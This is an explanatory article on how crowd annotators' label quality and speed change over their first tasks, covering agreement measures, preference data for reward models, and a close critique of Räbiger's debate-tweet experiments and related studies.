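# Learning effects in crowd annotators: how label quality changes over the first tasks, and what this means for human feedback data

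## How crowd labels and human feedback are collected, and what makes a label reliable

Data annotation is the work of assigning labels to items, such as tweets, images or pairs of chatbot answers, to train or test a machine learning system. The people who label the items are annotators (also called workers, labellers or raters). Researchers and companies often recruit them in large numbers through online platforms such as Prolific, and annotators recruited this way are called crowd annotators. Many of them learn the task by doing it. Someone who has never judged the sentiment of a tweet may judge hundreds within a week, and the first few judgements may differ from the rest. These changes are called learning effects, and they matter because a model trained on the labels can pick up mistakes that annotators made while they were still learning the task.

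### From a tweet to a trained classifier

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They describe four stages that most annotation projects share: designing the task, managing the annotators while they label, assessing the quality of the labels, and improving or settling them.

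The design stage produces a guideline. Here it might ask annotators to mark the writer's attitude as positive, negative or neutral, without mentioning sarcasm. The team then shows the tweet to three annotators who work separately. Two choose negative. The third chooses positive because of the word "great". Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had encountered this shortcut of labelling sentiment by keywords instead of reading the text.

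The team then combines the three labels into one, usually by majority vote, which here gives "negative" by two to one. The tweet and its combined label join thousands of others in a training set, and the team adjusts a classifier (a program that assigns categories) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. By then the data usually no longer includes the losing vote. It usually also doesn't show that one annotator was on their fifth tweet and another on their five-hundredth, unless someone kept a record.

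Majority voting improves accuracy when annotators make mistakes independently. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that all three make, and annotators who are new to the same vague guideline could easily make the same mistake.

To catch mistakes of either kind, teams check annotators' work against gold labels, which they accept as correct, often because experts supplied them. People interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that gold labels only work if they cover the concept properly. For example, if a gold set contains no sarcastic tweets, an annotator who looks for keywords will still pass the check.

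From here on, "label reliability" means how far a label can be trusted to match the correct answer or, where no correct answer exists, the annotator's own settled judgement. Measurement theorists use "reliability" more narrowly, for whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and use "validity" for whether the measurement is correct.

### From two AI answers to a reward model

Chatbots are harder to label for, because nobody can write down in advance what the right answer to an open request looks like. Developers therefore give annotators an easier task, the preference comparison, in which they judge which of two AI answers is better. Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

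In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, participants saw a question with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from A being much better, through "about the same", to B being much better. Some early projects used an eight-step scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that even with eight steps, developers trained only on which response won.

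In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they collected and used human preferences for long research reports. They assembled more than 5,000 research questions, generated several AI reports on each, and kept the two best. For each pair, at least three experts from a pool of 16 with a master's degree or higher independently chose the report they preferred overall, and a majority vote decided which report was labeled preferred and which rejected. Lv and colleagues used this data to train a program that writes grading criteria, though such data is more often used to train a reward model.

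A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, its score for that answer. No annotator ever supplies such a number. During training, the developers feed in a comparison, look at the two scores, and adjust the model slightly so that the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Then they do the same with the next comparison, and so on through the whole collection. If clear explanations keep beating muddled ones, the adjustments add up, and the model comes to score clear explanations higher even in answers that no person has compared. (The standard formula behind the adjustment is the Bradley–Terry model.)

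The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into reward modelling and fine-tuning. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators are for, treats these methods alongside RLHF because both learn from annotators' choices.

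AI systems now supply much of this feedback. A developer can ask a language model which of two answers is better, often giving it a written list of principles to apply. Lambert, in the edition of November 2026, puts the cost at under a cent per judgement, whereas a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. AI text has largely replaced human writing for the example answers that chatbots imitate early in training, but the picture is more mixed for comparisons. Academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix the newest models use. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy with little bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model.

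*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a recent example of such a bias. On 291 comparisons in which participants had a clear preference, an AI judge picked the participant's choice 59.6% of the time and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the score from always guessing the more common choice. Both favoured personalised answers more often than the participants did. A model trained on other participants' comparisons reached 72.8%. The sample is small, and people have an unusual advantage in judging whether they like an answer that draws on their own lives, so the result probably has little bearing on subjects such as mathematics. Lambert also describes research in which AI handles most comparisons and people judge the difficult ones. If practice moves that way, developers will buy fewer human labels and rely more on each.

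### Measuring agreement

Gold labels are expensive and most items don't have one, so teams instead measure inter-annotator agreement, or how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage is simple to compute but easy to misread, because two people who label at random will sometimes match.

Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same two batches of 100 tweets as positive or negative. One batch is mostly positive, and the other is evenly mixed.

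| Batch | Both positive | Both negative | Only Ana positive | Only Ben positive | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheerful | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Evenly mixed | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

In the cheerful batch Ana marks 90 tweets positive and Ben marks 85. If they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would choose positive on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the tweets and both would choose negative on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. That makes 78% agreement for no work at all. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains along with a dozen alternatives, corrects for this:

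$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32 for the cheerful batch and (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70 for the mixed batch. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements and can handle missing labels, so it suits crowd data, where few annotators label every item.

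The correction can produce a low kappa even when annotators agree on most items. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use stored preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. Their kappa was 0 because, given how often each accepted items, they would be expected to agree on 199 of the 200 by chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct. Pairs of them agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 on the same judgements.

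An agreement score depends on the mix of labels as well as on the annotators. This matters when comparing early labels with late ones, because kappa can fall if the later batch contains fewer negative tweets, even if nobody is labelling any worse.

### Why agreement is not correctness

James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. If the team labeling the runway tweet added a rule that any tweet with a positive word counts as positive, agreement would rise sharply, but every annotator who followed the rule would label the tweet incorrectly. Most of the annotation managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed still aimed for high agreement, even when they doubted that it was the best sign of quality, partly because outsiders expect to see it.

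Disagreement between annotators is also poor evidence of error. An annotator may have ignored the instructions, but the instructions may also not cover the case, or the item may contain too little information for anyone to decide, as when annotators must label the sentiment of the tweet "Landed in Leeds." Some answers also depend on the annotator's own values. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for cases where the differing labels are all plausible, because "disagreement" implies that they cannot all be right. Whether a joke is offensive may have several defensible answers, and a team that makes one of them the gold label is choosing whose view counts.

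Whether that choice is legitimate depends on the annotators' job, and Coyne distinguishes several. If annotators stand in for a system's designers, the designers can write gold labels and overrule any annotator whose labels differ. If annotators report on a matter of fact, their agreement is some evidence of the fact. But if they are there to represent what a population likes, or to have a say of their own, Coyne argues that teams should avoid checking labels against either gold labels or other annotators' answers, because the differences between people are part of what the team set out to collect. Preference comparisons are often of this last kind. Even when facts are at stake, the chosen answer only has to beat the other one, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

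### The same annotator on another day

Intra-annotator agreement is how consistently one annotator gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Checking it requires no answer key or second annotator, but researchers seldom measure it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it.

Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowd annotators label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On sentiment, annotators repeated their own label 69.2% of the time, while two different annotators matched 63.6% of the time, a gap of only 5.6 percentage points. The items were ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so labels for ordinary tweets would presumably be more consistent. On hard items, though, a fair part of the apparent disagreement between people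 may come from individual annotators changing their own labels.

Preference comparisons look similar. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because there were so few comparisons.

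A repeat test cannot show which of two conflicting labels to trust. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task weeks to months later. The segment boundaries were fairly consistent (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had devised the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the inconsistency. The task has no answer key, so there is no basis for treating the later labels as better than the earlier ones. The study covers only one reader and an unusual kind of text.

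In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 annotators who looked for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. Many labels changed, and the researchers asked whether the cause was greater competence, random noise or a changed worldview. Because they had no gold labels, they did not treat a rise or fall in the number of labels as progress until they had examined what the annotators wrote. One of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed expects change because, as you label, "your understanding of the construct will change". Lambert lists the effect of repeated labelling on an annotator's preferences as an open question in the field.

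Suppose an annotator's fifth task is a mildly grumpy tweet, which they label neutral, and their five-hundredth is a similar tweet, which they label negative. They may have learned with practice to notice complaints, or they may have become bored and started scanning for keywords instead of reading carefully. Their line between neutral and negative may also have moved after hundreds of cheerful tweets, without either label being a careless mistake. The two labels alone don't show whether the annotator has become better, worse, or only different.

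## The view that labels become more reliable after the first tasks

When an annotator labels two similar tweets differently, the most hopeful explanation is that they learned something in between. Räbiger, Spiliopoulou and Saygın (2018) develop this view in detail in *How do annotators label short texts?*. Räbiger (2018) gives a longer account of the same experiment in *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels* and concludes that labels become more reliable after annotators have labeled their first 20 to 40 tweets.

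### A model of the task

On this view, annotators learn what makes a tweet positive or negative as they label. Räbiger and colleagues call this understanding a conceptual model. It includes background knowledge and a sense of which features of a tweet matter. Räbiger's example is a person who labels tweets about the video game Dark Souls III without having heard of it. After some tweets, this person learns that it is a very difficult role-playing game and notices which words tend to go with which sentiment. They might at first read a tweet such as "died forty times tonight" as a complaint, and an hour later as something closer to praise.

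Annotators need time to build the model, so they should label the first items slowly. Once the model is good enough, they mostly apply it, and labelling time should drop to a roughly constant level. Räbiger calls the slow period the learning phase and the period after it the exploitation phase (here, the steady phase). The boundary mainly marks a change of pace, since Räbiger and colleagues found that annotators keep refining their model in the steady phase.

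They expect all this only where the task is hard enough to need a model. If people have to pick which of three pictures contains a human, everybody starts with a perfect model and has nothing to learn. This condition is sensible, and other researchers can test its prediction that people who already know a task well should show no learning phase. But it also makes the account harder to refute, because its defenders can answer anyone who fails to find a learning phase by saying the task was too simple.

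### The debate tweets

Räbiger collected 240,000 tweets posted during the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in September 2016, and kept 500 that had at least 23 words and no links or attachments. Annotators labelled each tweet as relevant or irrelevant, then as factual or non-factual, and, if non-factual, as positive or negative. If someone marked a tweet irrelevant, Räbiger ignored that person's other labels for it.

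The tweets were hard to label in the way this view requires. One asked whether Trump had really just called for law and order right after saying he felt justified in not paying his workers. Most people would probably call this a negative opinion, but read literally, it is a question about what somebody said. An annotator has to decide how to treat rhetorical questions before labeling it with any confidence, and then stick to that decision.

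The annotators were students with a background in computer science, 19 at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and 25 at Sabancı University in Turkey.

| Tweets per annotator | Magdeburg | Sabancı |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 13 |
| 150 | 8 | 9 |
| 500 (over three sessions) | 1 | 3 |

The students worked in a classroom with one of the experiment's designers present. Those in Magdeburg volunteered in their spare time, while those at Sabancı took part during a lecture. None were platform workers, who are usually paid by the item and can leave whenever they like. This makes the data cleaner, because supervised students have less reason to rush or cheat, but the experiment can't show how long a learning phase lasts for people whose pay rewards speed.

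The software picked tweets in random order, so the early tweets weren't systematically harder than the late ones. The instructions contained only a short description with a few simple, invented tweets, because Räbiger worried that real examples would bias the annotators. Students therefore had to learn mostly while labeling. A project with thorough training and worked examples might have a much shorter learning phase, or none.

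### Where the learning phase ends

Räbiger used only labelling times to find the end of the learning phase, and excluded the four students who labelled 500 tweets because there were too few of them. Räbiger took the group's median time for the first tweet in a session, the second, and so on, then compared the first *i* medians with the last *i* using Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to rank higher than those in the other. Räbiger repeated the test for many values of *i* and looked for the point where the difference stopped being significant.

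As a second method, Räbiger fitted one third-degree polynomial to the times up to tweet *i* and another to the rest, then looked at how the bend of the first curve was changing. Räbiger treated learning as ongoing if the bend was still easing off, and as over if the change was close to zero.

| Session | End of learning phase, by the test | End of learning phase, by the curves | Length Räbiger adopted |
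|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets, both universities | about 20 | between 16 and 25 | 20 |
| 150 tweets, Sabancı | about 40 | between 30 and 41 | 40 |
| 150 tweets, Magdeburg | more than 50 | between 30 and 41 | 40 |

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) pooled the groups and chose 25 for a follow-up experiment on easy and difficult tweets.

These numbers are less precise than they look, partly because the test compares overlapping sets once *i* passes half the session. In a 50-tweet session, the first 30 and the last 30 share ten tweets, and at 50 the two sets are identical, so the difference must be zero whatever the annotators do. The overlap can't have produced the result of 20, because the sets are still separate at that point. But part of the evidence that times stay level afterwards is that the difference remains non-significant, and in the short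 sessions the overlap pushes the difference toward non-significance.

Short sessions also tend to make the learning phase look shorter than it is. Suppose that learning takes 40 tweets. The last 20 tweets of a 50-tweet session are numbers 31 to 50, and half of those fall within the learning phase, so the test would compare tweets that were labelled slowly with tweets that were still labelled a bit slowly.

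In long sessions the test can err in the other direction. Suppose the first ten tweets of a 150-tweet session each take longer than any later tweet, and the other 140 times vary at random. Half of the first 20 times would then be slow, so they would still differ from the last 20. As *i* grows, the ten slow tweets make up a smaller share of the first set, but in the average case the difference stays significant until *i* is almost 40. A result of "about 40" could therefore come from a slow start of only ten tweets.

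The curves don't answer the question, because Räbiger judged them by eye at a few chosen values of *i*, and because the quantity being judged shrinks automatically as the curve gets longer. Stretching a curve of the same shape from 16 tweets to 25 cuts the rate at which its bend changes to about a quarter. Times did fall early in the session and then level off, in both countries and for both session lengths, but the figures of 20 and 40 are best treated as rough guesses.

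### Why longer sessions seemed to need more learning

Oddly, people needed twice as many tweets to learn the same task when the session was longer. Räbiger suspects that the progress bar caused the difference, though nobody tested this by removing it. Each tweet moved the bar by two per cent in a 50-tweet session, which may have encouraged people to pay attention and learn quickly, but hardly moved it in a 150-tweet session.

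Another of Räbiger's comparisons is mild evidence against the progress-bar explanation. Within each university, the short-session and long-session groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent on their first tweets. If one group had been learning twice as fast, some difference should have shown up. The groups were small, though, and the results came closest to significance around the point where the learning phase was supposed to end. The way the test behaves in short and long sessions could explain much of the gap even if the progress bar had no effect. Whatever the cause, a team labelling something else can't reuse these numbers. Räbiger recommends running a small pilot and measuring the times again.

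Räbiger also reports that labelling times became more homogeneous after the learning phase. The measure behind this claim, which Räbiger calls between-subjects variability, fell from 0.65 to 0.04 in Magdeburg and from 1.84 to 0.07 in Sabancı. Despite its name, it compares the first half of a phase with the second half, so the drop shows that people sped up a lot during the learning phase and hardly at all afterwards. The spread among annotators barely changed, going from 0.12 to 0.11 in Magdeburg and from 0.25 to 0.26 in Sabancı. Apparently, each person settled at their own pace, and slow annotators remained slow relative to the others.

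The four students who labelled all 500 tweets worked in three sessions, and their labelling times suggest that longer breaks may cause some forgetting. They resumed at their earlier speed after a break of up to a day, but after three to four days they started slowly before quickly returning to that speed. Räbiger takes this to mean that they had to relearn their conceptual models, but calls the result preliminary, and it rests on only four people. If it holds up, a crowd annotator who returns to a task every weekend would have many short learning phases instead of one long one, and the total number of items they had labelled would be a poor guide to whether they were still learning.

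### Speed is not reliability

The evidence so far concerns only how long annotators take, and people get faster for reasons unrelated to understanding tweets. For example, they learn where the buttons are, and they may also learn to skim.

Other studies have also found that annotators speed up without a matching change in quality. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled tweets in batches. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, but speed and quality changed independently. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which tested ways for people to mark errors in machine translations, found a small speed-up with practice, but this finding is only about time.

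*Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures* comes closer to a direct check. Students marked fractures on X-rays in daily sets of 100 images and became faster during the study. The researchers split each daily set into quarters and found average error counts of 1.16, 1.11, 1.11 and 1.15. The differences were not significant, so students labeled the first 25 images of a day about as accurately as the rest. Because these averages combine all the days, a poor start on the first day, when the conceptual model would be forming, could easily go unnoticed. The results do suggest that annotators who know a task don't need to warm up each day.

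Working slowly doesn't guarantee good labels either. In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, volunteers each scored 600 images of dried plants. The fastest took 25 minutes and one took more than 160, but time spent had no significant effect on accuracy. Researchers therefore need to measure label quality directly to show that it improves.

### Predicting annotators from their own labels

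Räbiger had no gold labels for the debate tweets, and it isn't clear who could have supplied them for such a divisive subject. The thesis therefore measures reliability indirectly. It trains one predictor on an annotator's early labels and an identical one on the same annotator's late labels, then compares how well the two predict that annotator's remaining labels. Räbiger assumes that the predictor that does better was trained on the more reliable labels.

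The predictor uses a simple method called k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which stores the labelled tweets and does no further learning. Given a new tweet, it finds the *k* most similar stored tweets and returns their most common label, so with *k* = 1 it copies the label of the closest tweet. Räbiger chose kNN because it resembles one way people might label tweets, which is to reuse the label they gave a similar tweet earlier.

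How well this works depends on what counts as similar. Räbiger counted how many words have to change to turn one tweet into the other (the edit distance) and adjusted for length:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{number of words in the longer tweet}}$$

"That was a great answer on taxes" and "That was a terrible answer on taxes" differ in one word out of seven, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. They would be very close neighbours, and a predictor that copied one's label to the other would be wrong. Räbiger acknowledges that accounting for the sentiment of words could improve the measure, but points out that many debate tweets quote the candidates, and that tweets sharing a quotation end up as neighbours. Two other ways of counting shared words gave the same results.

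Scoring the predictions takes some care, because a prediction can be partly right. The usual score for a classifier, F1, combines two numbers. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

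The hierarchical version counts the labels on all levels. For example, if the annotator labelled a tweet relevant, non-factual and negative, a predictor that gets only the last label wrong still receives some credit.

| Prediction | Labels in common | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, non-factual, negative | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Relevant, non-factual, positive | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
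| Relevant, factual | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0/1 | 0/3 | 0.00 |

For a whole set of tweets, the hierarchical score adds up the counts before working out precision and recall.

The comparison itself then goes as follows for a student who labelled 50 tweets.

1. Take the learning phase to be 20 tweets long, as the labelling times suggested.
2. Give one predictor the labels of tweets 1 to 20, and the other the labels of tweets 31 to 50. (Each "predictor" is really three, one for each level of labels.)
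3. Have the early-trained predictor predict the student's labels for tweets 21 to 50, and the late-trained one the labels for tweets 21 to 30.
4. Compare the predictions with the labels the student actually gave, and compute the hierarchical F1 for each predictor.
5. Repeat with different values of *k*, from 1 to 9.

For a student who labelled 150 tweets, the training sets are the first 40 and the last 40. Räbiger trained each predictor on one person's labels, because each annotator develops their own conceptual model. The predictions are also checked against that annotator's own labels, so the comparison measures only how well some of a person's labels predict others. Someone who misread the instructions in the same way throughout would score well.

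The late-trained predictor scored higher at every value of *k*, in both Magdeburg and Sabancı. The gap narrowed as the number of neighbours increased. Räbiger plots the scores but doesn't state the size of the gap in the text or report a significance test for it.

Two groups of students in different countries gave the same result, which is some evidence for this view. The late-trained predictor also did better at every *k*, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Every *k* uses the same labels and tweets, so a lucky set of late labels would do better at most of them. Räbiger also argues that the annotators had learned a concept because the scores hardly changed between *k* = 1 and *k* = 9, when otherwise they would have gone up and down. But a predictor that nearly always returns an annotator's most common label would also produce steady scores.

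The narrowing gap is roughly what a learning phase full of mistakes would produce. If early labels contain more random slips, a predictor that copies a single neighbour will reproduce them, while a vote among several neighbours will correct many of them. This isn't proof, because the test tweets differed between the two predictors, and late labels might be easier to predict merely because they are more uniform. Still, it is the most direct support for the view in the thesis, and Räbiger is confident enough in it to suggest discarding early labels or having annotators redo them.

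### The same texts, labelled twice

A cleaner comparison has people label the same items before and after practice, so that differences between items can't affect the result. Markiewicz and colleagues did this with 150 dialogues in which annotators identified techniques of social influence. They taught language models the task using the first-round labels and, separately, the last-round labels, then tested the models in each case against the labels the annotators had given to about 800 other dialogues in between.

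The score is Jaccard similarity, the number of techniques that two lists share divided by the number of distinct techniques across both lists. DeepSeek-V3.2 received the labelled dialogues as examples in its prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the full set.

| How the model used the labels | First-round labels | Last-round labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 3 examples | 0.4523 | 0.4534 | 0.0011 |
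| DeepSeek, 10 examples | 0.4874 | 0.4962 | 0.0088 |
| DeepSeek, 30 examples | 0.5214 | 0.5363 | 0.0149 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.2684 | 0.2753 | 0.0069 |

The later labels gave better results in every comparison, and with DeepSeek the gain grew with the number of examples, as expected if the later labels are better. But the gains are small, and they depend on how the researchers combined the five annotators' labels. The table counts a technique as present if at least three annotators marked it. When the researchers required only two, the difference between the rounds was negligible.

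The team also held a session after the first round to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. Both the test labels and the last-round labels date from after that session. If the session changed how people read a definition, the last-round labels would match the test labels better than the first-round labels, even if practice had no effect.

The changes in the labels do look like annotators refining a conceptual model. Annotators marked almost the same total number of techniques in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but distributed them differently. They kept "Flattery", which is easy to recognise, about three quarters of the time. They kept the vaguer "Liking" only 41% of the time, and often replaced it with something more specific. Random slips would have moved labels in both directions about equally, but "Liking" fell by a quarter overall and another technique, "Labeling", rose by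 almost half. The annotators were therefore changing their minds systematically, though it is harder to say without gold labels whether the new labels were better.

The annotators felt more competent and more certain by the end, though they found the last round more demanding and rated their own performance lower. Agreement between annotators does little to show whether their labels became more reliable. It rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.383 to 0.405) and stayed flat among the adolescents, parents and teachers (0.290 to 0.286). The change across all annotators was not statistically significant.

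### Improvement measured against an answer key

Medical images have the advantage that experts can supply reference labels. In *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) hired five people without medical training to judge from spine scans how much height each vertebra had lost. The annotators labeled the same 3,761 vertebrae repeatedly, with a neural network proposing answers in some passes but not others. Between the training passes and the last three passes, their F1 scores rose by 6.79 points without proposals and by 9.19 points with them.

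That is a substantial improvement in correctness, or at least in agreement with the reference labels. The proposals also became less useful as annotators learned. They raised F1 by 3.27 points in the first three passes but by only 0.41 in the last three, presumably because annotators by then knew most of what they could learn from the network.

Two features of the study probably inflate the gain. The researchers dropped one of the five annotators, who never reached the required score, along with that person's training passes, so the figures cover only people who could learn the task. And because everyone labelled the same images repeatedly, some of the improvement may come from remembering particular vertebrae. A crowd annotator normally sees each item once. The gains also built up over far more labelling than 20 or 40 tweets, since one pass covered thousands of images.

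In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied 426 people who used a phone app to compete for small cash prizes by classifying short ultrasound clips of lungs. Participants decided whether each clip showed B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, and whether the streaks were separate or merged. The researchers tracked how often each person's last 25 answers on a set of test clips matched the majority view of six experts. On average, this agreement rose with practice and reached 80 to 81% after about 75 test clips. The experts' own accuracy on the same clips stayed roughly constant.

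The conceptual-model account predicts the experts' flat line, since they already had a model of the task when they started. The flat line also makes it less likely that the clips simply became easier. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, by contrast, the experts were the ones who improved. But those experts knew psychology or communication in general and had to learn an unfamiliar list of 20 techniques, whereas the ultrasound experts had years of practice in reading exactly this kind of image.

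The crowd's curve is harder to apply to ordinary labelling. After many of the clips, the app immediately revealed the accepted answer, so people were being taught as well as practising. The tweet annotators got no such feedback. The test clips were also mixed in with others, so someone who had seen 75 of them had labelled more than 75 clips in total. People could also stop whenever they liked. If those who were bad at the task gave up early, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything. Duggan and colleagues plotted a separate curve for the 114 most skilled users, which started higher and rose less steeply but still rose. Dropping out may therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

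Self-selection is a bigger worry in the study of dried plants. Online volunteers who annotated more images were more accurate, and the researchers treated this as a sign that practice helps. But this is a comparison between different people, and volunteers with a good eye for plants may well enjoy the work more and therefore stay longer.

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people who labelled images under clearer or vaguer instructions became faster, and their accuracy tended to increase, as they worked through the images. However, most of the increase in accuracy came from images whose correct label was "barrier-free". Annotators could have produced that increase by becoming more willing to choose that label, without getting better at telling those images apart from the rest.

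Räbiger also cites an older study in which Baldridge and Palmer had an expert and a non-expert label language data. Predictors trained on the non-expert's labels were at first worse than those trained on the expert's, but caught up after about six hours of annotation. This again suggests that practice makes labels more useful for training, and that in a demanding task the improvement can take far longer than one 90-minute session.

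### Trained and untrained annotators

If people improve because they build a conceptual model, training should be able to give them one in advance, and trained annotators should outperform untrained ones from the start. Räbiger draws this conclusion and cites earlier experiments in which training made crowd workers faster and more accurate.

Training workers first doesn't always make a difference. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, crowd workers sorted photographs of the retina into healthy and unhealthy. The researchers scored each group by how well its judgements separated the images that experts considered healthy from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Workers who had to complete training first scored 0.94 and those who hadn't scored 0.93, a difference within the margins of error. A group of "masters", a status the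 platform gives to workers with a good record, scored 0.89. General experience of crowd work was evidently no substitute for knowing this task, and may not have helped at all. However, these scores are for whole groups, and pooling many people's judgements could hide a learning phase in individual workers.

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, studied a task with more to learn. Their workers solved complicated web searches, which require finding a good strategy among many possible ones. The researchers compared five kinds of training, and showing workers an expert's solution beat the others on nearly every measure. Workers who see an expert's solution get a strategy they would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Someone judging whether a retina looks healthy may have no such strategy to find, or may pick it up within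 a few images.

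## Easy and difficult items in an annotator's first tasks

Items within a single task also differ in how much an annotator has to learn to label them well. An annotator hardly needs a conceptual model to label a tweet that calls a candidate a disgrace, but does need one to label a rhetorical question about law and order. You might therefore expect beginners to label easy tweets well from the start and to make most of their early mistakes on difficult ones.

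*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* reports a second experiment on the debate tweets, and its results don't obviously fit that expectation. With labels from late in the session, predictors trained on easy tweets usually beat those trained on difficult ones. With labels from early in the session, most comparisons were ties. Räbiger, whose thesis includes the experiment, suspects that annotators' many early mistakes hide the effect of difficulty. If so, the ties would be further evidence of a learning phase. But the experiment is too weak to establish this, and some of its results suggest that difficulty matters from the start.

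### Scoring difficulty

Nobody had marked the tweets as easy or difficult, so the researchers calculated a score for each tweet by adding three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{agreement} + \text{certainty} + \text{speed}$$

Confusingly, they call this a difficulty score although higher scores mean easier tweets.

The agreement part combines the three levels of labels (relevant or irrelevant, factual or non-factual, positive or negative):

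$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{m_i}{n_i} \times \frac{m_i}{M}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of annotators who labeled the tweet on level $i$, and $m_i$ is the number who chose the most common label. $M$ is the sum of the three $m_i$, plus one for each level that ends in a tie. The first fraction measures agreement on a level, and the second gives more weight to levels with more majority votes.

The researchers illustrate the formula with four annotators who all consider a tweet relevant. Three call it non-factual, and of those three, two call it negative and one positive. Therefore, $M$ = 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

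| Level | Labels | Agreement | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 relevant | 4/4 | 4/9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3 non-factual, 1 factual | 3/4 | 3/9 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 negative, 1 positive | 2/3 | 2/9 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.84, but the paper prints 0.92 because its sum uses 2/2 for the third level, where the formula gives 2/3. The thesis and a follow-up study, *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* by Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues, repeat the error. The formula is correct, so the error may be confined to the example.

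In a second example, two annotators label the tweet factual and two label it non-factual, and the two who choose non-factual both call it negative. This tweet scores 0.78, only 0.06 away from the corrected score of the first example. The two tweets are in the right order only because of the extra point for ties. Without that point, $M$ would be 8 and the second tweet would score 0.88, making it the easier of the two despite the even split.

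For the certainty part, the researchers trained a nearest-neighbour predictor on 40% of an annotator's tweets and applied it to the other 60%. The predictor's certainty about a label depends on how many of the *k* most similar tweets carry it:

$$\text{certainty} = \frac{\text{neighbours with that label} + 1}{k + \text{number of possible labels}}$$

With three neighbours and two possible labels, certainty is 4/5 if all three neighbours agree and 3/5 if two do. The researchers averaged these values over the annotators, kept the highest average on each level, and took the mean of those three averages.

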